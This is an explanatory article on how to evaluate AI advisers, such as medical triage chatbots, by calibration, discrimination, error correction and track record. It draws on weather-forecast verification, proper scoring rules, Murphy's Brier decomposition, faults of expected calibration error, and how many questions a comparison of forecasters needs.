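# Judging AI advisers by calibration, error correction and track record

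## What it means to judge an adviser by its record

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives information or advice, such as a forecast, risk estimate or recommendation, to a person who makes the decision and is free to ignore it. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) studies systems that advise experts such as radiologists, who form their own judgement, then see the machine's, then decide. Many AI advisers now serve people who have no expert judgement of their own. To judge an adviser by its record is to compare its advice with what turned out to be true over many cases, regardless of how fluent or well reasoned the advice looks. Meteorologists have argued about how to do this since the 1880s, and researchers now apply meteorologists' methods to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

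A man of fifty who feels a tightness in his chest at eleven at night might ask a chatbot whether it can wait until morning. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten of ChatGPT's health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* gives those hours as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., so the figure is largely explained by clinics being open only nine hours a day. Still, it is ordinary to ask a health question at night. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool meant, among other things, to recommend how urgently a user should see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a first point of contact, where an error may reach the patient with no clinician in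 between.

Suppose the chatbot answers, with 90% confidence, that the pain is probably muscular and can wait. Anyone deciding whether to rely on it would want to know three things that a single accuracy figure can't show. The first is whether answers it gives with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. The second is whether it has stopped giving advice that was found to be wrong, for example last month, when somebody had the same symptoms. The third is whether a good average, earned mostly on sore throats and pulled muscles, holds for someone having a heart attack.

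### The terms

In an invented example, a thousand people describe chest pain to a chatbot over a year, and 50 of them need an emergency department that night. The **base rate**, how often an event happens in the whole set of cases, is 5%. The crudest possible adviser would be a program that prints "wait until morning" for everybody and gives each answer a 95% chance of being right. That 95% is its **stated confidence**, the probability a system gives that its answer is right or that an event will happen. Its **accuracy**, the share of its answers that are right, is also 95%, because 950 of the thousand could wait.

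An adviser has good **calibration** if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% prove true, and likewise at 60% or 95%. The fixed-answer program is perfectly calibrated. Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus average accuracy, so the program would have been overconfident by four percentage points if it had attached 99% to the same answers. But it lacks **discrimination**, the ability to give higher probabilities to what turns out true than to what turns out false. It gives 95% for both the heart attack and the pulled muscle, so the number doesn't help tell them apart.

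This also happens with real systems. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found datasets on which an AI system's confidence was much the same whether its answer was right or wrong. Calibration is easier to repair than the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a statistical adjustment can often bring stated confidence into line with observed accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows the limits of such an adjustment. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025, committed to 554 placements in a collaborative task. Its internal probabilities averaged 97%, but only 53% of the placements were right. Rescaling lowered the average to 53%, which removed the overall overconfidence but made the probabilities no better at separating right placements from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right placement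 had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 64% of the time before rescaling and about 62% afterwards, where chance would give 50%.

Numbers like these come from two sorts of data. A **benchmark** is a fixed set of test cases with known answers, scored the same way for every system. An example is fifty written descriptions of chest pain for which doctors have already settled the right level of urgency. A **track record** is a dated list of advice given before anyone knew the outcome, together with the outcomes, such as what the chatbot told people in March and what their hospitals had found by April. A benchmark's builder chooses the mix of cases, which can change the score a lot. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11% accuracy for six language models on 50 written cases, half of which were emergencies. A program that sent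 everybody to the emergency department would have scored 50% on that test, but would score 5% on the invented thousand.

**Error correction** is a lasting fall in errors on similar cases, caused by information about earlier errors. For example, a chatbot might have been telling women with jaw pain and nausea to rest. If the developer finds out and changes the system, and it then tells the next hundred such women to go to hospital, that counts as error correction. An apology within one conversation does not count if the next user gets the old advice, and neither does a new version that scores higher for reasons unrelated to the earlier errors.

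Last, a **rare high-stakes case** is one that seldom occurs and in which wrong advice does far more harm than usual, such as the 50 emergencies among the thousand. Ramaswamy and colleagues stress that advice that is not urgent enough does more harm than advice that is too urgent. The first may delay or rule out life-saving treatment, while the second mostly leads to extra visits to the doctor.

### How the three properties come apart

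An adviser can be well calibrated without ever learning from its mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, and 80 are right. If it answers the same questions a year later, still 80% confident in each, and gets the same 20 wrong, its calibration hasn't changed. Comparing its confidence with its accuracy doesn't reveal that the errors were repeated, because 80% confidence already allows for 20 wrong answers in 100.

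An adviser can also correct many of its errors and remain poorly calibrated. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 75% over a year because its developers fed its errors back into it, but it claims 95% confidence throughout, it is still overconfident by 20 points at the end of the year. A user who takes the 95% at face value will still trust it too much. In medicine, *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* links overconfidence to dropping alternative diagnoses too early and requesting fewer tests. Too little confidence in a correct diagnosis leads to unnecessary tests.

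An adviser may also be calibrated and improving, yet still fail on rare cases. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 cases are common and 10 are rare, and that an adviser gives every answer 90% confidence. If it is right on 896 of the common cases and 4 of the rare ones, its average accuracy is also 90%, even though it is wrong on most of the rare cases. Learning from its errors does not obviously help. Of the 100 errors, 94 come from common cases, so a developer who simply worked through the list would spend nearly all the effort on those.

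ChatGPT Health's accuracy was uneven in a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues. It chose the right level of urgency in 93.0% of responses to semi-urgent cases but only 48.4% of responses to emergencies. The emergency figure comes from four written cases covering two medical conditions, far too few to give a failure rate for emergencies in general. The test also collected a recommended level of urgency but no probability, so it measured accuracy and not calibration. Overall accuracy would reveal little of the gap between the two rates. If one case in a hundred were an emergency and the rest were semi-urgent, overall accuracy would be about 92.6%.

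Good calibration on one kind of question also doesn't guarantee good calibration on another, at least in people. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to give better-calibrated probabilities, then tested them on different tasks. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Experiments would have to show whether language models behave the same way, but nobody should assume that a model calibrated on trivia questions is also calibrated on questions about chest pain.

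### Why weather forecasting became the model

An early dispute over how to score an adviser concerned tornado forecasts. In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, each stating whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always predicted "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

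Finley's forecasts were nonetheless worth having. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, and he had forecast 28 of them, at the price of 72 false alarms. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and less than 1% of his all-clears, which is real discrimination. Percentage correct simply could not show it, because the base rate was so low. Gilbert proposed a measure that subtracts the hits a random guesser would get, and on it Finley earned 0.216, where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another, on which the same forecasts earned 0.523. So one record supported three quite different impressions of the forecaster, and the choice among scores has occupied the field ever since. (The Brier score, now the usual choice for probabilities, dates from 1950.)

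In 1965 the US National Weather Service began including a probability of rain in its public forecasts across the country. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded from such programmes that weather forecasters can give probabilities that match how often the events occur. By 1984, when *Probability forecasting in meteorology* reviewed this work for statisticians, meteorology was the only field with very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers had evaluated in detail.

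Rain forecasts are easy to score, for reasons that have little to do with forecasters' skill. Many forecasts are available. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) checked almost 13 million rain probabilities from three providers, collected over two years and matched to 734 observation stations. Outcomes are known within days and are clear, since a gauge either registers measurable rain in the stated hours or does not. Tornado forecasts were harder to score. Finley himself complained that more than 800 reporting stations could not cover his districts, so a tornado that nobody saw could count as a correct "no tornado". A rain forecast also doesn't affect whether it rains, even though people carry umbrellas because of it.

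That much data reveals even small faults, and Bickel and colleagues found many. Most of the Weather Service's warm-season probabilities fell outside their strict band for good calibration. When The Weather Channel, a commercial provider, gave a 70% chance of rain, rain fell 84% of the time. That 14-point gap may not matter to someone planning a picnic, but it might change an electricity company's plans. The channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead did worse than repeating the base rate every day would have done. A forecaster who did that would be well calibrated, they note, but never "sharp", their word for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Weather forecasting still makes errors, but it is a model field because anyone can find and measure them.

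These conditions matter for learning as well as for scoring. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, argue that experience produces expertise only when feedback is immediate and accurate and the task is predictable. Rain forecasters, for example, get such feedback every day.

Medicine has plenty of cases but often lacks the other conditions for judging an adviser by its record. If a man waits until morning on a chatbot's advice and then goes to hospital, the chatbot's record doesn't include what happened to him. The right answer may also be in dispute. In the ChatGPT Health test, the doctors accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency as reasonable for half of the written cases. Advice also changes the outcome, since the patient who goes to hospital gets treatment. Policy advice is harder to judge in all these ways. Comparable cases are few, results take years, the parties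 disagree about what would count as success, and a government that heeds a warning may prevent the event that would have confirmed it. In business, the difficulty depends on the kind of advice. A forecast of next week's sales in 500 shops can be judged much like a rain forecast. Merger advice is harder to judge because a firm makes few mergers, waits years for the result, and never sees how the option it rejected would have turned out.

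### What each kind of evidence can answer

Few advisers work under the conditions of a rain forecaster, so researchers use several methods to judge them. They use theory to establish what a given score rewards and how many cases a record needs before a good result means much. In controlled tests, they ask a system questions with known answers and record its stated confidence to see whether it matches accuracy on questions of that type. Forecasting tournaments do the same for events that have not yet happened, so the answers cannot be in any system's training data. In experiments on learning, researchers give a system information about past errors and count how many recur in the same or similar cases.

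Stress tests try a system on dangerous cases written by researchers, in numbers that ordinary use might not supply for years. They can reveal failures but not how often real users encounter them. Experiments with people who take the advice measure whether their decisions improve, which scoring the adviser alone cannot establish. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that a less accurate system may be the better adviser to an expert if it is strong where that expert is weak. Only observation of systems in use captures both the real mix of cases and the real consequences, but it is also the approach most often missing data on outcomes.

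## Theory: how stated confidence is scored

Scoring an adviser's stated confidence takes two numbers for each case: the probability p that the adviser gave, and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not. Researchers mostly use one of three formulas to turn N such pairs into a single figure. The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the two numbers:

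Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

An adviser that says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, where lower is better. An adviser that always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The **logarithmic score** depends only on the probability that the adviser gave to what actually happened. It is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the cases:

Log score = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

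The logarithmic score gives an 80% forecast a penalty of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. It differs most from the Brier score near certainty. A single case adds at most 1 to the Brier sum, so being wrong at 99.9% adds hardly more than being wrong at 99%. The logarithmic penalty is 4.6 for being wrong at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. An adviser that gives 100% to something false gets an infinite penalty, which later successes can't offset.

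**Expected calibration error** (ECE) works on groups of cases. The analyst sorts the cases into bins by stated probability (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), takes the gap between average stated probability and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases n:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |average p in the bin − average y in the bin|

### Why a proper score favours the honest number

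Suppose an adviser's real estimate of the chance of rain is q, but it is free to report any p. With probability q it rains and the squared error is (1 − p)². Otherwise the squared error is p². The expected Brier score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report p doesn't affect the last term, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. An adviser with an estimate of 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.25 if it reports 90%. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, so the honest report is again best. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) calls a scoring rule **strictly proper** if only reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty.

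A score can easily lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, without the square, an adviser with an estimate of 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%. It would do best to report 100% whenever its estimate was above 50%. A developer who trained systems on that score would teach them to overclaim. ECE isn't proper either. An adviser with well-founded estimates ranging from 5% to 95% can get an ECE near zero by ignoring them and always reporting the base rate.

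### Murphy's decomposition and two advisers

In 1973 Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. Group the cases by the exact probability stated. Let w be a group's share of all cases, p its stated probability, f the frequency of events in it, and b the base rate. Then

Brier = Σ w(p − f)² − Σ w(f − b)² + b(1 − b)

or, in Murphy's terms, reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

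The proof starts within one group, where every case has the same p. The previous derivation, with f in place of q, therefore gives an average squared error of (p − f)² + f(1 − f) for that group. The second step is to average f(1 − f) over the groups. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) does this with the law of total variance, by which the average variance within the groups equals the total variance, b(1 − b), minus the variance between the groups.

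Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination and is high when the groups' frequencies lie far from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the cases, so no adviser can change it.

Suppose two advisers each estimate the probability of an event in the same 100 cases, and the event occurs in 20 of them. Adviser A says 20% every time. Adviser B says 80% for 20 cases, and the event occurs in 14 of those. B says 10% for the other 80, and the event occurs in 6.

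| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.04 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.100 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.500 | 0.344 |

A is perfectly calibrated and B is not, because B's 80% should have been 70% and its 10% should have been 7.5%. But B is far more useful. If a hospital with twenty free beds followed B's forecasts, 14 of the twenty people it admitted would need a bed. A gives no grounds for choosing one person over another, so the hospital would have to pick at random, and about four of the twenty would need a bed.

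The uncertainty term equals the Brier score of an adviser that always gives the base rate, as A does. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) derives a simple test of usefulness from this: resolution should be larger than reliability. B passes easily. B also has the better logarithmic score. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that strictly proper scores can generally be split into the same kinds of parts, including when there are more than two possible outcomes.

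Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, divide forecasting into two jobs, sorting cases into groups and assigning a probability to each group. Correcting only B's numbers, from 80% to 70% and from 10% to 7.5%, would lower its Brier score to 0.0975. That correction needs hindsight, but they prove that it also works as a running method, which replaces each forecast of 80% with the frequency of events on the earlier occasions when the adviser said 80%. Over a long enough record, this removes the whole penalty for miscalibration, even if the pattern of outcomes keeps changing. Correcting the numbers this way cannot turn A's forecasts into B's, because A has put every case in one group.

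Finley's tornado forecasts are a real example of good sorting with poorly calibrated probabilities. If his warnings count as 100% and his all-clears as 0%, his 95 errors in 2,803 forecasts give a Brier score of 0.034. Always forecasting the base rate of 1.8% would have scored 0.018. Changing the probabilities to 28% for warnings and 0.9% for all-clears, the rates at which tornadoes actually followed each, lowers his score to 0.015, which is better than the base-rate score. Comparing Brier scores from different sets of cases is misleading. For example, Finley's original 0.034 looks much better than B's 0.100, although B scored much better than its base-rate forecast and Finley scored worse than his.

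### Faults of ECE

ECE was misleading about A and B because it doesn't measure discrimination. It can also mismeasure calibration itself. Suppose an adviser says 72% on 50 answers, of which 46 are right, and 78% on another 50, of which 29 are right. With bins ten points wide, all 100 answers fall into the same bin. Average confidence and accuracy there are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. With bins five points wide, the two sets fall into separate bins. The adviser is underconfident by 20 points on the first set and overconfident by 20 on the second, so the ECE is 0.20. In the wide bin these opposite errors cancelled out, which hid the fact that the adviser was right less often when it was more confident.

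Narrow bins are also a problem because they hold few cases. Five answers given at 90% confidence can't be right exactly 90% of the time. Even if each answer has a 90% chance of being right, chance alone produces an average gap of about 12 points between stated confidence and accuracy. With 500 answers, the average gap would be about one point. ECE therefore tends to make a well-calibrated adviser with a short record look miscalibrated.

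There is no standard choice of bins. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models, uses ten equal bins, with a warning that results are sensitive to the number of bins. It also reports a smoothed version of ECE, which has no bin boundaries. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) adds an eleventh bin for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. It also reports overconfidence separately, because ECE doesn't show whether an adviser is overconfident or underconfident. For example, an adviser that is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 whether it always claims 90% confidence or always claims 70%.

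### Comparing systems of different accuracy

The Brier score needs no bins, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues use it as their main measure of calibration, but it also measures accuracy. Suppose two systems state 90% confidence in every answer, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%. Their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.17. ECE also varies with accuracy, and is 0.30 for the weaker system and 0.10 for the stronger. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to calling the stronger system better calibrated based on such scores, because both systems state the same confidence and differ only in how often they are right.

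They propose three ways to control for accuracy:

- Score two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong.
- Reweight one model's answers until its share of right answers matches the other's.
- Have both models rate the same pool of candidate answers.

They applied these controls to eight pairs of openly available models. Some pairs compared a small model with a large one, and others compared the same model with more or less reasoning before it answered. They used five benchmarks and measured confidence in three ways: asking the model for a number from 0 to 100, reading off the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was correct, and asking the question ten times and counting how often the answer agreed with the first.

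Across the 120 comparisons, the model with the lower ECE stayed ahead under all three controls in 28.3% and fell behind under all three in 10.0%. In the rest, the result depended on the choice of control. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracy differed by less than ten percentage points.

In one reversal, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered factual questions and gave their confidence as a number. The small model was right 32.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.507, while the large one was right 49.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.329. Reweighting reversed the ranking, with ECEs of 0.472 for the small model and 0.519 for the large one. If both models were overconfident at every level, their average stated confidence was about 82% or 83%. The large model's lower ECE before reweighting would then be due to more correct answers rather than more cautious confidence ratings.

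These controls have their own bias. Suppose one system always says 80% and is right 80% of the time, and another always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. If researchers reweight the stronger system's answers until only 60% are right, its 80% becomes 20 points too high, and it ranks behind the weaker one. So a reversal doesn't prove that the original ranking was wrong. Yang and colleagues recommend the reweighted figure as the default for comparing models. That figure helps researchers tell whether a model's advantage comes from accuracy. But the uncontrolled gap is the relevant one for a patient who reads "90%" on a screen, because the patient needs to know how often the system is right when it says 90% on the questions it actually gets.

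### Calibration without knowledge

Statisticians have long known that calibration is weak evidence of skill. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a forecaster who learns the outcome of his last forecast each day before making another. The forecaster is coherent, which means that his probabilities obey the laws of probability. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. For example, he must believe that rain will fall on 30% of the days to which he gives a 30% chance of rain.

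This theorem describes what the forecaster expects, which may differ from what happens. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent but is likely to be proved wrong within days. Dawid himself found the theorem troubling because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent one gives that possibility a probability of zero. He wondered whether a coherent forecasting method could correct itself well enough to avoid the problem, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can.

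Dawid thought the difficulty harmless for a machine. He gave the example of a medical diagnosis program, which people use tentatively and change or discard when its probabilities don't match what happens to patients. The same applies to an AI adviser. Its probabilities may be consistent with one another and still be wrong, and people can find this out only by checking them against outcomes.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, asked whether a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent that chooses the weather and may try to make the forecaster look bad. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can win by sending rain whenever the rule gives less than a 50% chance of it and keeping the day dry otherwise. But if the forecaster chooses partly at random, Nature can't know the forecast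 in advance, and the forecaster can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather.

Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration* (2011) gives a proof that a forecaster can be very nearly calibrated without knowing any meteorology. The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the weather. If Nature had to reveal its method for choosing, including the odds of any dice it rolls, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest percentage point, and end up very nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, implies that the forecaster can do equally well without the revelation. So there is a randomised method that works against every possible sequence of weather, using only a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

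Replacing calibration with a cleverer pass-or-fail test doesn't help much. The survey describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that covers any test with two reasonable properties: it gives a verdict after a finite number of forecasts, and it almost always passes someone who knows the true probabilities. The theorem shows that an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can almost always pass it too.

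A calibrated record of any length therefore can't prove that an adviser knows the subject. To identify expertise, Foster and Hart recommend comparing advisers' Brier scores on the same cases. If rain falls at random on half of all days, no method can expect a Brier score below 0.25. But if the weather has a pattern, a forecaster who recognises it can score lower, while one who is merely calibrated may not.

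Few real advisers could use Foster and Vohra's method, since it requires a long run of forecasts with the outcome revealed after each. But rescaling a model's probabilities, as in the GPT-4.1 example, also produces calibration that is no evidence of expertise in the subject.

### Calibration within subgroups

Suppose an adviser tells each of 1,000 people with chest pain that they have a 10% chance of an emergency, and 100 of them do have one. The adviser is perfectly calibrated overall. But if 10 of the emergencies are among the younger 500 people and 90 are among the older 500, the actual rates are 2% and 18%, so the 10% estimate is too alarming for the younger group and too reassuring for the older one. The adviser would be calibrated within subgroups only if its stated probabilities matched the frequency of emergencies in each age group.

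This stricter demand makes it harder for an adviser to be calibrated but useless. To meet it, the adviser has to forecast 2% for the younger people and 18% for the older ones, which gives it some discrimination and lowers its Brier score from 0.090 to 0.084.

The hard part is deciding which subgroups to check. Foster and Vohra's survey gives the example of weather that alternates between two dry days and two wet ones. A forecast of a 50% chance of rain every day is right on average, both overall and on odd-numbered and even-numbered days separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so the forecast is badly wrong on the days that follow them. The survey also reports that a randomised method can, in the long run, pass every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out. The method starts with no knowledge of the pattern, but to pass in this example it must end up forecasting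 rain after two dry days.

Dawid's theorem also covers calibration on a subset of days, provided that whoever picks the days decides whether to include each one before its outcome is known. Someone who knew the outcomes could pick only the dry days and make any forecaster seem to overpredict rain. For an AI adviser, this means choosing the subgroups before looking at the results. Otherwise a search through enough combinations of age, sex and symptoms will turn up one in which the adviser did badly by chance. This is more likely when the adviser has seen only a handful of people in each subgroup.

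### When an error in confidence changes a decision

Whether a miscalibrated probability does any harm depends on what the user does with it. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L from an event that has probability p. Without the precaution, the average loss is pL, so the **cost-loss rule** is to take the precaution when p is greater than C/L. For example, a precaution that costs $5 and prevents a $100 loss is worth taking when the probability exceeds 5%.

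The table applies the rule to advisers A and B, with a loss of 100 for each event that nobody guarded against. It gives the total cost over the 100 cases to a user who takes each adviser's numbers at face value. The last column shows the user's total cost with B if B's 80% and 10% were corrected to 70% and 7.5%.

| Cost of precaution | C/L | Following A | Following B | Following B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
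| 5 | 5% | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 8 | 8% | 800 | 800 | 760 |
| 25 | 25% | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 75 | 75% | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,000 |

When the precaution costs 25, B saves its user 900, and its calibration errors do no harm. When it costs 5, B's better discrimination has no value, because even its lowest probability justifies the precaution for everybody. Calibration matters in the rows for 8 and 75. B states a probability of 10% where the truth is 7.5%, so a user with a threshold of 8% takes 80 precautions that aren't worth their cost. A user with a threshold of 75% acts on B's 80%, although the true 70% didn't justify it, and does worse than with A. An error in confidence changes the decision only if the user's threshold lies between the stated probability and the true one. In this example, B is worse than A only for thresholds between 70% and 80%.

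The Brier score summarises such costs over all possible thresholds. A user's avoidable cost is the amount by which their cost exceeds that of someone who knew the outcome in advance. Suppose L is 1. If the event doesn't happen, users with thresholds below p took a needless precaution, and the avoidable cost averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is p²/2. If it does happen, users with thresholds above p failed to take a precaution they needed, and the average is (1 − p)²/2. Both are half the squared error, so the average avoidable cost is half the Brier score. This calculation weights all thresholds equally. Weighting each threshold c by 1/[c(1 − c)] instead gives the logarithmic score, which puts much more weight on thresholds close to 0 or 1.

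In rare high-stakes cases, the threshold for taking a precaution is close to 0%, because the possible loss is so much larger than the burden of the precaution. Suppose a trip to the emergency department is worthwhile when the chance of a heart attack exceeds 2%. If a chatbot tells a group of patients that their chance is 1% when it is really 3%, they stay at home when they should have gone. The gap used to calculate ECE is only 0.02, and the error adds just 0.0004 to the Brier score, the same as saying 50% when the truth is 52%. The logarithmic penalty is about sixteen times as large for the first error as for the second. If the chatbot had instead said 10% when the truth was 5%, its error would have been larger on all three measures, but the patients would have gone to hospital either way.

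## Theory: how much a track record can prove

Over the 100 invented cases, adviser B had a Brier score of 0.100 and adviser A had 0.160. If the cases had been real, B's lead could still have been luck. B scored better than A by 0.60 on fourteen cases and worse by 0.60 on six, so a few different outcomes would have changed the result a lot. The **standard error** of the average gap, the typical size of its chance error, is about 0.027. B's lead is a little more than twice that, and two equally good advisers would finish at least 0.060 apart about one time in forty. So 100 cases are just about enough to tell an adviser that sorts cases well from one that doesn't sort them at all, but most real choices are between advisers that are much closer together.

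### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose two advisers answer the same n questions, and someone records the gap between their squared errors on each. If these gaps have a standard deviation of s, their average has a standard error of s/√n. Analysts usually call an average gap significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good advisers would produce such a gap only 5% of the time. But a real advantage can fall short of that line through bad luck. For it to clear the line 80% of the time (80% **power**), the true gap g has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So g must equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives

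n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/g²

With s = 0.1 and g = 0.01, the answer is 784 resolved questions. Halving the gap quadruples the number.

| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed if s = 0.1 | Questions needed if s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 196 | 784 |
| 0.01 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 0.005 | 3,136 | 12,544 |

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that the gap in squared error on one question has a realistic standard deviation of 0.1 for advisers whose forecasts typically differ by about ten percentage points. If the two forecasts are q and r, and the outcome y is 0 or 1, the gap is (q − y)² − (r − y)², which equals (q − r)(q + r − 2y). Changing y from 0 to 1 moves the gap by twice the difference between the forecasts, and the standard deviation of y is at most one half. The luck of the outcomes therefore contributes a standard deviation of at most |q − r|.

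The true gap between an adviser that knows every true probability and one that is always ten points off is 0.01. MacKay calculates that the less accurate adviser would still come out ahead 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. Even over 400 questions, the better adviser's lead is significant only about half the time, which is why the formula gives 784 questions.

MacKay won his department's tournament on the 2010 football World Cup, in which entrants gave probabilities for 64 matches. He beat the runner-up, who used probabilities from bookmakers' odds, by 0.002. MacKay estimates that a margin of about 0.02 would have been needed to identify the best forecaster, and concludes that he was probably lucky.

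These numbers assume that both advisers answer the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this design for language models because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for another, and the shared difficulty cancels out when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. This can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. If the advisers answer separate sets of questions and each adviser's squared error has a standard deviation of 0.2, finding a gap of 0.01 takes 6,272 questions for each of them.

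A language model may also answer differently when asked the same question again, which adds noise. In one of Miller's worked examples, with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap in accuracy from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. A track record has no such repeats, since each user got one answer.

### Why correlated questions count for fewer

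Five questions about one election are not five independent tests of an adviser. Suppose the questions come in groups of m, and the gaps between two advisers have a correlation of ρ within each group. The standard error is then the same as it would be for

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent questions. With 784 questions in groups of 28 and a correlation of only 0.1, the comparison is worth 212 independent questions. If all the questions share one cause, adding more of them soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.05, no number of questions is worth more than 20 independent ones.

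Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the test gave only as much information as roughly a thousand independent questions. Related questions are harder to identify in forecasting, where a war or a pandemic can affect the answers to questions on quite different subjects.

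*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who must answer many questions in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. The honest method is to estimate each probability under each possible winner of the presidential election and then average the two. A forecaster who instead assumes one winner will do very well if that candidate wins and badly otherwise.

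Coin flips give a simple version of the problem. Someone secretly picks a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with equal chances. One forecaster says 2/3 for every flip, another says 1/3, and an honest one says 1/2. The average logarithmic penalty is 0.64 for the forecaster who guessed the right coin, 0.87 for the one who guessed wrong and 0.69 for the honest one. Averaged over both coins, the honest forecaster does best, with a penalty of 0.69 against 0.75 for each of the others. But in a long contest, the forecaster who happened to guess the right coin almost always wins.

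Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, with different starting dates as well as different outcomes, so that one election matters in only one of them. A forecaster who gambles is unlikely to guess right every time. The number of available periods limits this method. Four elections provide only four independent tests of a forecaster who bets on elections, even if thousands of questions depend on them.

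### Why the best of many looks better than it is

Suppose twenty equally good advisers enter a tournament, and each one's average score has a standard error of 0.01. If their luck is independent, the winner's score will on average be 0.019 better than its true level, because the winner is the luckiest of the twenty. With 100 entrants, the average gap is 0.025. A buyer who picks the winner will usually see it score worse the next year.

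Luck can even keep the best forecasters from winning. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 entrants and 100 questions, in which the entrants' typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. Between two entrants, the more accurate one usually won. An entrant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with 15 points about 78% of the time. But the tournament winner most often ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate entrants never won.

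This happens because the best entrants all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score. Middling entrants made larger errors in random directions. These errors hurt most of them, but there were enough middling entrants that a few happened to err towards what actually occurred. The result depends on Aldous's assumptions. When he made even the best entrants inaccurate, with errors from 15 to 45 points, more accurate entrants were more likely to win, though by less than he thinks most people would guess. He also assumed that entrants err independently, whereas real forecasters read the same news and often err together.

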